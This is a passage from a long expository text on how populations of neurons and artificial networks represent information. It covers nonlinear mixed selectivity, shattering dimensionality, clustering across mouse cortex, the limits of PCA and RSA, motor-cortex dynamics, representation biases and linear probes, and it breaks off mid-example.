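There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four stimuli "yes" or "no". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from this network. It cannot label the red circle and the green square "yes" and the other two "no", or the reverse. This is the exclusive-or problem (XOR). The red circle and the green square have opposite coordinates, so when we add their readout values, the weighted terms cancel, leaving twice the constant, 2c. The red square and the green circle also have opposite coordinates, so their values add up to 2c as well. Labeling the first pair "yes" and the second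 "no" would require 2c to be both above and below zero.

Adding thousands more linear mixers would leave the points in a plane, because each mixer is a weighted sum of a and b. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction (2020)* makes this point against the common inference that mixed selectivity implies high-dimensional activity. A population of neurons that respond to several things can have activity with few dimensions or many, and only nonlinear mixing adds dimensions beyond those the separate variables provide.

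With unit "ab" the points span three dimensions. In the coordinates (a, b, ab) they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A readout now has three weights and a constant, which are enough to give the four stimuli any four values, so all 16 labellings are possible. The missing labelling needs only a weight on "ab" itself, which is +1 for the red circle and the green square and −1 for the other two.

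Shattering dimensionality is a measure of this ability. It is the share of two-way groupings of the conditions that a linear readout can separate, which here rises from 14 out of 16 to 16 out of 16. (Some researchers count only groupings into equal halves. There are three of those, by colour, by shape and by XOR, so the score rises from two-thirds to one.) An increase from 88% to 100% seems modest, but the gap widens quickly with more variables:

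| Yes-or-no variables | Conditions | Possible labellings | Available without nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 (41%) |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 (3%) |

These figures are calculated without noise, and a grouping counts as decodable only if the readout is right about every condition. Many more groupings count if the readout only has to beat chance.

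### Monkeys remembering pairs of objects

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this kind of mixing in 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. Depending on the task, they then either judged whether a new sequence matched or picked out the two objects in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

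To find out how much the classically selective responses mattered, the team removed them. If a neuron fired more in one task than in the other, they added noise to its activity until its average was the same in both. The way its activity varied across objects could still differ between tasks. They did the same for the first and second objects. The team could still decode the task and each object from the population's activity.

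The small example shows how a network can carry information about colour even if none of its units has an average colour preference. Take a network with only the units "b" and "ab", neither of which has an average preference for red or green. The red stimuli are the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the green ones are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the colour is red if the two numbers match and green if they differ. No linear readout can separate the colours, because a weighted sum of units without an average colour preference has no average colour preference either. The decoder has to identify the combination and infer the colour from that. Rigotti's result therefore shows that the information was present without classical selectivity, but a different test is needed to find out whether a simple readout could use it.

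To estimate dimensionality, the team labelled the conditions "yes" or "no" in many different ways. For each labelling, they trained a linear readout on some trials and tested it on others. Testing on new trials matters because noise moves the points out of their plane, so a readout may find a separation that exists only in the training trials. When the monkeys answered correctly, the dimensionality estimated from the number of successful labellings was as high as the 24 conditions allowed.

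On error trials, the dimensionality of the neural responses collapsed. The identities of both objects could still be decoded accurately from the neurons on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys had not missed or forgotten either one. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, trace the loss to the nonlinear part of the responses and conclude that the animals had the separate pieces of information but failed to combine them in a usable form.

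Researchers later found something similar in mice that were rewarded for choosing a direction determined by the XOR of two cues. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex (an area involved in navigation) carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice took about as long on both kinds of trial, so they probably hadn't just stopped paying attention. Neither study manipulated the nonlinear responses, and some other lapse could have disturbed both the responses and the choice. But the link with behaviour is much better evidence that mixing matters than the existence of mixed neurons alone.

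### The case for mixing and its price

Fusi and colleagues use these findings to argue generally that complex behaviour needs nonlinear mixing. They start from the premise that information in a population is useful only if other neurons can extract it. The retina, for example, already contains all the information needed to recognise an object, yet recognising one takes an elaborate visual system. Fusi and colleagues use a linear readout as a conservative standard for whether information can be extracted.

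The number of ways a linear readout can label the task conditions grows exponentially with the dimensionality of its inputs, and specialists keep that dimensionality low. Suppose one group of neurons codes only variable a, another codes only variable b, and each variable has k values. Each group spans at most k − 1 dimensions, and the offset from the origin adds one more, so the total is at most 2k − 1, while there are k² conditions. With ten values per variable, specialists reach at most 19 of 100 possible dimensions. A linear readout would therefore be unable to produce most of the responses that depend on both variables, even if the specialists carried all the information about the task.

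Nonlinear mixing removes this limit if the neurons mix in different ways, because a thousand copies of unit "ab" add only one dimension. The differences between conditions must also be repeatable and large compared with the noise in the directions that separate them. If all this holds, an animal can learn a new response to the same situations by changing only a readout's weights.

The argument is mathematically sound, but its weakest step is using a linear readout as the standard. A brain can add another layer of neurons between the specialists and the response, as the visual system does between the retina and recognition. That layer would still have to mix the variables nonlinearly to solve XOR, so the argument shows that nonlinear mixing must occur somewhere before the response, but not that it must occur in any particular area.

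It also doesn't explain why mixing is so common, since a network may mix its inputs without needing to. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a network whose units feed back into one another through fixed connections. Of its 1,000 units, 99.9% showed an interaction between two task variables. Fusi and colleagues likewise describe random connections as an extremely efficient way to generate mixed selectivity. If almost any nonlinear network with disordered connections mixes its inputs, finding mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex is weak evidence of what function evolution or learning shaped them to serve.

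Fusi and colleagues acknowledge that mixing also has a drawback, since high-dimensional activity can make it harder to generalise from a few examples. They describe an animal that must tell which side a sound is louder on, using two neurons that each respond to sound in one ear. Only the difference between the two neurons' activity matters. A readout trained on a few noisy sounds may rely on an accidental pattern in their sum, so it would do better if the two dimensions were first reduced to the difference.

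The four stimuli make a drawback of mixed selectivity easy to calculate. Suppose a readout is trained only on circles to tell red from green, with each unit weighted by how much its responses to the two colours differ. The units "a" and "ab" respond identically to circles, so they get equal weights and the readout computes a + ab, which separates the colours perfectly. For squares, ab equals −a, so the sum is always zero and the readout can't tell red from green. With only the units "a" and "b", it would have put all its weight on "a" and identified the colour of both shapes correctly.

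A modest amount of nonlinear mixing can still support both flexibility and generalisation. If unit "ab" responds at half strength, the same rule gives it half the weight, and the readout computes a + ¼ab. For squares this is ¾a, which still has the right sign. All 16 labellings remain possible as long as noise does not drown out the weaker unit. The abstract geometries that other researchers have found in the brain are somewhat like this.

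### Clusters or a cloud

Even if most neurons are mixed, they might still come in types. One group could combine colour and shape in a certain proportion, while another combined shape and reward. Researchers call a population categorical if its neurons form such clusters, and category-free if their response profiles vary without gaps. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity (2023)* represents each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its selectivities to different variables. Classical specialists form clusters along the axes, while unstructured mixing gives one round cloud. Intermediate cases include a stretched cloud and several clusters that do not line up with any single variable, so a categorical population need not consist of cells that each code one thing.

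David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland (2014) trained rats to judge the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and recorded from the posterior parietal cortex. Neurons differed in how strongly they reflected the animal's choice and the type of stimulus, but they seemed to combine the two at random. The team compared each neuron's profile with those of the most similar neurons and found no more similarity than chance would produce, so the neurons did not appear to form distinct groups.

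Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in evaluating outcomes. Their rats made odour decisions of varying difficulty for rewards of varying size. The team grouped the neurons by their responses across all these conditions, without telling the algorithm what to look for. The neurons fell into distinct clusters, each matching a single variable in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, carried one variable, the combined value of the choice. This is the best evidence for specialists outside the sensory areas, because it links a type of response to an anatomical type of neuron. It also suggests that researchers who expect mixing could mistake a specialist for a mixed neuron. A neuron that responds purely to confidence may look mixed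 when analysed by odour, side and reward, because confidence depends on several of them.

Theory gives some support to both results. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints (2022)* argues that efficient networks should represent different factors in different neurons when they have to generalise to new combinations of those factors. In its networks trained on nonlinear problems, mixed units appeared, but the factors separated gradually towards the output.

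### Forty-three regions of mouse cortex

Raposo and Hirokawa studied different areas with different tasks, so either difference might explain their disagreement. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by comparing 43 regions of the mouse cortex during one task. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task and share the data. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials the pattern appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others it appears on the right that often.

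In the first version, the team fitted a model to 13,733 neurons to estimate how strongly each responded to eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, its outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. (A revised version gives the total as more than 14,000.) The team then treated each neuron as a point in the resulting eight-dimensional space and asked whether the points within a region formed clusters.

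A clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even when the data has no real groups, so the team needed a standard of comparison. They measured how close each neuron was to others in its own cluster compared with neurons outside it, and averaged the result. They then generated the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and the same correlations between variables, and ran the algorithm on those. Repeating this many times showed whether the real clusters were better defined than the artificial ones. The comparison mattered in the primary visual cortex, where some of the groups that seemed obvious by eye also appeared in the artificial data.

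Only three regions passed after correcting for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the upper-limb area of the primary somatosensory cortex. The clusters also became weaker from sensory to cognitive regions, in an order that other researchers had derived from anatomical connections (rank correlation of −0.63). A second analysis using average firing rates in 16 conditions instead of the fitted model gave nearly the same correlation.

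Posani and colleagues suggest that the primary sensory areas inherit their clusters from separate streams of input, and that areas further along blend those streams. The decline in clustering fits this explanation, but they did not trace the inputs to test it. The clusters also don't look like classical visual or auditory specialists. In the visual cortex, the block, whisker movement, contrast and choice contributed most, and one cluster combined side, contrast and choice. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* describes neurons in these areas as behaving "in specialized ways", which is true only in the sense that they fell into clusters.

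Clusters reappeared when the team pooled neurons from different regions. Two of the four larger groups of regions they tested were significantly clustered, as was the whole cortex. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where districts differ clearly but opinions within each are mixed. Larger samples could explain part of the effect, because they make weak clusters easier to detect. But the pooled prefrontal neurons still showed no significant clustering, so sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

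If a region had k perfect clusters, all the neurons within a cluster would respond alike, and the population would behave like k large neurons with at most k dimensions. The study did find that activity spread across fewer dimensions in regions with clearer clusters (a correlation of −0.75). Yet shattering dimensionality was above 90% of its maximum in every region. Both can be true because a readout can use a direction in which activity varies little, as long as the noise in that direction is also small.

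That last figure needs careful interpretation because later versions of the analysis first merge conditions that a region's activity does not distinguish. A region that distinguishes only six conditions can then score as well as one that distinguishes sixteen, even though its activity allows only 64 labellings instead of 65,536. Equal scores therefore do not mean regions are equally flexible.

### How far one task can take the conclusion

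Fusi, one of the senior researchers on the mouse study, told the Zuckerman Institute that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions". The evidence supports this for the wheel task and the eight variables. A neuron specialised for something else, such as a place or the size of a reward, would look weakly responsive or oddly mixed. Reward size was one of the main things Hirokawa's team varied but was not among the eight variables, so the mouse data do not refute the finding in rats. Fusi acknowledges in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

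On average, the model explained 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on individual trials. The team also dropped neurons for which the model did not improve enough on a simple average, to keep unresponsive cells from dominating the result. They report that other thresholds gave similar results, but this is still a milder form of the selection that Olshausen complained about, and the analysis does not show what the discarded cells were doing. Failing the test is also inconclusive, because a region's neurons may have no types or the clusters may be too weak to detect in a sample that could be as small as 50.

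Estimates of dimensionality depend even more on the experiment. Fusi and colleagues point out that the number of conditions sets an upper limit, no matter how many neurons researchers record. A task with four conditions can reveal at most four dimensions, counting the offset. Adding conditions raises the limit only if the neurons respond differently to them. In a study where monkeys reached in 27 directions, the limit would be about nine if every three neighbouring directions produced roughly the same response. A low estimate may therefore reflect the task rather than the brain area.

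This helps explain an apparent contradiction. In the mouse data, the spread of activity across dimensions increased from sensory to cognitive areas. Scott Brincat and colleagues (2018) found the reverse in monkeys, with dimensionality falling steadily from visual through intermediate to prefrontal areas. The monkeys categorised stimuli by motion or colour, depending on a cue. Their visual areas closely tracked the stimuli, while the prefrontal cortex mostly represented the category and the rule that applied. The mice saw one kind of pattern that varied only in side and contrast, which gave the visual cortex little to represent. The monkeys saw a range of colours and motions, and had to reduce them to a choice between two categories. Each task therefore favoured high dimensionality at a different end of the hierarchy. The two studies also differ in species and in how they measured dimensionality,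 so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

The way an area represents information can even change within a single trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers while researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex. Some neurons responded to only the number, its order or the decision, and others responded to combinations of these. Early in the trial, the population represented the numbers in detail, along with their order. By the time of the decision, it represented "same" or "different" in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen. A readout of the decision trained on some pairs of numbers also worked for other pairs.

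## Population geometry and the assumption that variance means importance

A readout of "same" or "different" can work for new pairs of numbers only if their points lie in suitable places in activation space. Researchers call the arrangement of the points (their distances, angles and dimensions) the representational geometry. Researchers who study it don't have to name neurons one by one, and can find order even when all the neurons in a population are mixed. But most methods for describing it keep the directions in which activity varies most and discard the rest, so researchers who use them assume that large variations matter more than small ones.

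### State spaces, subspaces and manifolds

Neuroscientists often call activation space "state space", because each point in it describes the state of the whole population at one moment. As the activity changes, the point traces a path. A subspace is a flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin. A manifold is a smooth shape that may curve, such as a ring or the surface of a ball.

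Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the subspace that contains most of the activity. It subtracts each unit's average response and finds the direction along which the points have the greatest variance (the average squared distance from the centre). It then finds the direction at a right angle to the first that has the most remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps only the first few of these principal components.

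Suppose that in the network with units "a", "b", "a + b" and "ab" for colour and shape, "ab" responds at half strength. The units' variances are then 1, 1, 2 and 0.25, for a total of 4.25. The first principal component is proportional to a + b and has a variance of 3 (71%). The second is proportional to a − b and has a variance of 1 (24%). The third is unit "ab", with the remaining 0.25 (6%). An analyst aiming to explain 90% of the variance would stop after two components and lose the only unit that makes XOR possible. Those two components are also the sum and difference of colour and shape, rather than colour and shape themselves, because PCA doesn't use information about what the experimenter varied.

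Researchers disagree about whether the few dimensions they keep are how a circuit computes or just a convenient summary. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries shows that innocuous-looking choices in applying dimension reduction can make either view appear true.

They also disagree about how many dimensions there are, partly because the word has two meanings. The neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, distinguishes embedding dimensionality, the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the activity, from intrinsic dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold itself. A sheet of paper folded into an origami crane takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates still locate any word printed on it. Similarly, suppose eight head-direction cells each fire for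 a different one of eight directions. One number, the direction, identifies each of the eight points, yet PCA finds seven components of equal size. Perich gives an example from rats, in which PCA on more than a hundred grid cells found about six dimensions, while a method that allows for curvature found the surface of a doughnut, which has two.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares the geometries of two systems. The analyst measures the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of conditions in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. Researchers can therefore compare a monkey's brain with a computer model without matching each neuron to a unit. But like the similarity kernel that van Meegen and Sompolinsky criticised, RSA can't show which units carry the information.

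RSA is sensitive to variance too. Suppose a network has a colour unit that responds at +3 or −3 and a shape unit that responds at +1 or −1. Two stimuli are 2 apart if they differ only in shape, 6 apart if they differ only in colour, and 6.3 apart if they differ in both. In the same order, the distances are 0, 6 and 6 in a network with only the colour unit, and 2, 0 and 2 in a network with only the shape unit. The two-unit network's distances correlate at above 0.99 with those of the colour-only network and at −0.44 with those of the shape-only network. An analyst would probably conclude that the two-unit network ignores shape, although one of its units encodes shape perfectly.

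### Abstract geometry

As the four stimuli showed, a readout trained to tell red from green on circles may fail on squares. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) define a variable as represented in an abstract format if a linear readout trained on some conditions also works on conditions left out of its training. They call the readout's accuracy on the left-out conditions cross-condition generalisation performance. Ordinary tests of a readout use held-back trials from the same conditions it was trained on.

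For a readout to generalise in this way, the step from green to red should point in roughly the same direction for both shapes. With only the units "a" and "b", the step is (2, 0) for both circles and squares, so the cosine of the angle between the steps is 1. With "ab" added at full strength, the steps are (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2), which are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. At half strength, it is 0.6. Bernardi and colleagues used a cosine of this kind, the parallelism score, as a second measure of abstraction.

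They tested both measures on monkeys that saw one of four images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for two of the images but only avoided a time-out for the other two. Every 50–70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning between two sets, or contexts. Nothing on the screen showed which context was in force, so the monkeys had to keep track of it. After a switch, they performed better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had inferred the change from the other images.

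Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into equal halves in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. The team tested all 35, not just these three, in recordings of 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before a new image appeared, a linear readout could decode most of the splits as they applied to the previous trial, but very few were abstract. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas. The action could be decoded in all three but was abstract only in the prefrontal areas.

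After the image appeared, a readout could decode the context from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there was at chance. Decoding alone would not have revealed this failure to generalise. The choice of geometric measure also mattered. According to Bernardi and colleagues, researchers who looked only for clusters of points from the same context would have wrongly concluded that context was abstract only in the hippocampus.

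As a test with a known answer, the team trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. All 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four could be decoded from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two splits it had learned to report were abstract.

The link with behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalisation for context fell significantly in all three areas, while the fall in ordinary decoding accuracy was not significant. But in the prefrontal areas the two measures fell by nearly the same amount on average (0.069 and 0.065 for generalisation, 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding), and the decoding figures were about three times as uncertain. The errors may therefore reflect a general loss of information about context rather than a change in geometry.

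Later work suggests that animals acquire abstract geometry through learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found that neurons' selectivity for context in one set of stimuli did not carry over to another set at the start of learning (a correlation of −0.15) but did by the end (0.37). *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found mixed neurons in people who chased virtual prey with a joystick, and describes a population geometry that generalises between the characters' positions and the direction of gaze.

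Cross-condition generalisation still depends on the analyst's choices. The readout must be linear, and any variable it finds must group the conditions in the experiment. Within those limits, though, testing every split of the conditions makes researchers much less likely to find only the variables they had in mind.

### What the motor cortex encodes

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from population recordings of the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, studied cells in its arm area while monkeys reached in different directions. Each cell fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for others, so a single cell gave only a rough indication of where the arm was going. The team treated each cell as an arrow along its preferred direction and added up the arrows:

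P = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

where Cᵢ is the preferred direction of cell i and wᵢ is the change in its firing during the movement. The sum, called the population vector, pointed in the direction of the reach.

This explained how broadly tuned cells could specify a precise movement. But adding arrows in physical space always gives another such arrow, so the method could only return a direction. The choice of cells also favored a directional result, because the population in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets in three-dimensional space* (1988) consisted of 475 directionally tuned cells.

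A population vector can point in the direction of a reach even if the cells encode something other than direction. For example, four cells might each control only one muscle, which pulls the hand north, east, south or west. A reach to the north-east would activate the north and east cells equally, and their vectors would add up to north-east.

Eberhard Fetz objected in 1992 that researchers usually selected neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and ignored the rest. Even the activity of neurons with known links to the muscles often looked quite unlike the force they helped produce. He suggested that the search for explicit codes might be a distraction. In 2000 Emanuel Todorov used a model to show how cells that only command muscles could appear to encode hand velocity. A muscle produces less force while it is shortening quickly, so the cortex has to send it a stronger command for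 a fast movement, and the cells' activity therefore correlates with velocity. The population vector can still be used to predict movement, for example to control a cursor, but these objections undermine it as evidence of what the cells encode.

An alternative is that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the current state largely determines the next one. The Simons Foundation (2020) traces this idea to 1992 and notes that it was hard to test without population recordings. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, contrast two equations:

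rₙ(t) = fₙ(velocity, position, …)

ṙ(t) = f(r(t)) + u(t)

In the first, the firing rate of neuron n depends on properties of the movement. In the second, the rate of change of the population's activity r depends on r itself and on outside input u.

To look for such dynamics, Churchland and colleagues devised a variant of PCA called jPCA. They kept the six largest principal components of the activity and fitted the equation ẋ = Mx within them, where x is the activity and M is a matrix that can only describe rotation. In two dimensions, such a matrix gives ẋ₁ = −ωx₂ and ẋ₂ = ωx₁, which moves x around the origin at a constant rate ω. They then picked the plane in which the rotation was strongest.

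In monkeys making 27 to 108 kinds of reach, the population's activity rotated briefly in this plane, always in the same direction, even for opposite reaches. The plane captured 28% of the variance on average. In simulated cells tuned to velocity, and in recordings from the monkeys' muscles, the same method found no consistent rotation. If the activity simply followed the movement, it should have rotated faster during fast reaches than slow ones, but its speed hardly changed.

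jPCA always returns the best plane of rotation it can find, so the argument depends heavily on these controls. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) found a simpler pattern in some of the same data. The 218 neurons they examined tended to peak in the same order whatever the reach. A consistent order of peak firing is enough to produce rotation, just as plotting a sine wave against a cosine wave produces a circle.

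To confirm this, the team simulated 218 neurons that shared almost nothing with the motor cortex except the order of firing. Each neuron's activity rose and fell once, a millisecond after that of the neuron before it, and its strength varied at random between conditions. jPCA returned circles when the starting time of the whole sequence also varied between conditions, but not when all the neurons fired together. Lebedev and colleagues add that Michaels and colleagues had obtained rotations from simulated direction-tuned neurons once those neurons fired in a consistent sequence. This weakens the 2012 study's comparison with simulated velocity-tuned cells, which did not fire in such a sequence.

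In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham (who also worked on the 2012 study) asked more generally whether a population structure follows from simpler properties expected in almost any recording: activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated, and some conditions evoke similar responses. They generated artificial data that matched the real correlations across times, neurons and conditions but were otherwise random. The motor cortex recordings showed stronger dynamical structure than the artificial data, so those properties alone don't account for it. This probably doesn't rule out Lebedev's explanation, because a firing sequence ties particular neurons to particular moments, and the artificial data preserved the correlations among neurons and among moments only separately.

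*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* provides better evidence for the dynamical view because its method is not designed to find rotations. It arranges the data in a three-dimensional block, with sides for neurons, conditions and times, and measures which side has the simplest structure. If the responses reflect a few outside variables, every neuron mixes the same few signals, so the block should be simplest across neurons. If they reflect internal dynamics, every condition follows the same rules from a different starting point, so the block should be simplest across conditions. All the visual cortex data sets were simplest across neurons, and all the motor cortex data sets were simplest across conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only the dynamical ones reproduced the motor cortex result.

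The rotations may occur only during certain movements. Researchers did not find them in the primary motor cortex of monkeys grasping objects, where activity resembled that of a sensory area driven mainly by its inputs.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Churchland and colleagues kept six principal components, which restricted their search to the patterns that accounted for the most variance in the data. Nobody can fully check what such a choice misses in a brain, because nobody knows everything the brain computes. Researchers can choose what an artificial network computes, so they can check whether the same kind of analysis misses any of it.

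Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties, called features, of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which extends XOR to four variables. The other 27 entries were irrelevant. The networks learned to report both features perfectly for lists they had not seen before.

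In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then looked at the last hidden layer, where a single weighted sum of the activations can compute either feature. They predicted every unit's activation from the value of one feature and calculated how much of the total variance this explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. A tenfold gap in variance is only about a threefold gap in signal size, which the output layer can offset with larger weights.

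An intervention confirmed that the weaker signal mattered to the output. The team calculated the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activations. This could reverse every answer about that feature, and only extremely large pushes changed the answers about the other feature. The hard feature's answers took a smaller push to reverse.

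PCA gives a misleading picture of this network. On the first two components, the inputs form two clusters that correspond to the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature did not improve until they kept at least four components. Training networks on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

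RSA has a similar problem, as one would expect from the example with strong colour and weak shape. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard features appeared less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Measuring similarity by the angle between activity patterns, which is less obviously tied to variance, gave much the same result.

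### Why the variances differ

Lampinen and colleagues identify the order of learning as one of two reasons that easy features take up more variance than hard ones. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner tend to take up more variance. When the team trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can compute the XOR of X and Y as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These use different intermediate steps and produce different patterns of activity. Measuring only the variance explained by the final answer misses the variance due to the intermediate steps. To include it, the team gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant entries its own label and measured how much variance all the labels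 explained together. This alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features. When the team also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

Factors besides difficulty also affect how much variance a feature explains. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers that output several features in turn, those output earlier usually explained more variance. There were also exceptions to the general pattern, such as one type of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour sooner. An analyst therefore can't correct for the effect just by giving more weight to complicated features.

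In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with the objection that "bias" is the wrong word for this, since the two features require different computations and the difference in variance has consequences of its own. The hard feature is easier to disrupt, for instance. When both features were highly and equally predictive of a label, new classifiers trained on the network's activations to predict that label favoured the easy feature. The team replies that their main concern is the analyst's conclusions, because PCA and RSA direct attention to only some of the features the network uses, however one describes the network. This reply is convincing, since variance is a reasonable measure of how robust a signal is but a poor guide to everything a network computes.

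### Computing with encrypted numbers

The 2025 paper also uses homomorphic encryption to show how different a system's activity patterns can be from the computation it performs. This form of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. A simple version encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. It turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. That is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. The computer has multiplied the original numbers correctly without using either of them.

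This toy version only handles multiplication and would be easy to break. Fully homomorphic encryption allows arbitrary computations on encrypted data that is very hard to decode. A system can therefore compute with a variable even if no simple readout can recover it from the system's internal states. The example is weak evidence about brains or ordinary AI models, because nothing suggests that they encrypt their activity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, and that similar constraints may push learned systems towards simpler formats.

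### Comparing brains and models

If brains represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, as these networks do, a model could match most of the variance in a brain recording while missing the more complex computations. Researchers often judge models against a "noise ceiling", which they may estimate from how well one individual's neural activity predicts another's. But two individuals could compute the same hard feature through different intermediate steps, so neither's activity would predict the other's well. Researchers would then count part of the computation as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

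No one knows whether brains share this tendency. Biological neurons are noisy, so a brain that relied on a feature would have some reason to give it a larger signal than an artificial network needs. Lampinen and colleagues mention different learning rules and the need to save energy as other reasons brains might differ.

Ignoring variance would not help either. In the network with two features, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the output, so an analysis that treated every dimension equally would mostly describe irrelevant activity. The team could pick out the hard feature because they had chosen it and could list all 16 input patterns relevant to it. Researchers can rarely do this for a natural system.

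## Decodability and what a probe's success or failure shows

Lampinen and colleagues could find the hard feature in their network, although it accounted for little of the variance, because they knew its value for every input. A probe is a readout trained on labelled inputs, so it relies on the same kind of knowledge and can detect a signal with very little variance.

Formally, the analyst has N inputs, the activations h₁, …, h_N that they produce in one layer, and a label yᵢ for each input. The analyst chooses a family of functions F and a loss ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is, and then looks for the function f in F that minimises

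(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(hᵢ), yᵢ)

The network's weights stay fixed while the probe f is fitted, and the probe's score is the accuracy of f on held-out inputs. For a linear probe, the family F contains only linear readouts. An MLP probe is a small network with one or two hidden layers. The score therefore depends on the layer, the labels, the family and the loss, as well as on the network.

### Four claims from one score

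Researchers use high probe scores to support four claims. The weakest is that information about the variable is present in the activations, which requires only that some function, however complicated, predicts the variable better than chance. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the full input to a deterministic model determines its activations, so they cannot contain information that the input lacks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) acknowledge in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer has lost nothing from the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Finding that information is present may therefore show only that the layer has not discarded it.

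A stronger claim is that the information is explicit, meaning that a simple readout can extract it. Many neuroscientists call a property explicit if a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to recover it. To support the claim that information is explicit, the analyst has to restrict F to simple readouts and check that the probe has not just memorised the labels.

Some researchers go further and claim that the network computed the variable. They then need to show that the variable was harder to read from the input, or from a network with random weights, and that the probe did not compute it.

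The last claim is that the network uses the information. A probe's score cannot establish this, because the probe's fit does not depend on what the network does next. To test it, researchers have to change the information inside the network, for instance by removing the direction that the probe found, and see whether the network's behaviour changes. A network can also use information that is not explicit, if a later layer extracts it.

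### Two mistakes with four stimuli

Suppose a network has only the units "a" and "b", for colour and shape, and an analyst probes it for ab. This is the XOR problem again, so a linear readout can get at most three of the four stimuli right. The readout a + b − 1, for example, is wrong only about the green square, where ab is +1 but the readout gives −3. In practice the score would probably be worse. Because ab is uncorrelated with a and with b, the two most common losses, squared error and logistic loss, are lowest here when both weights are zero, and the probe then makes the same prediction for every stimulus.

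An analyst who concluded that the activations contain no information about ab would be wrong, since colour and shape together determine it. A probe with two hidden units can compute

max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1

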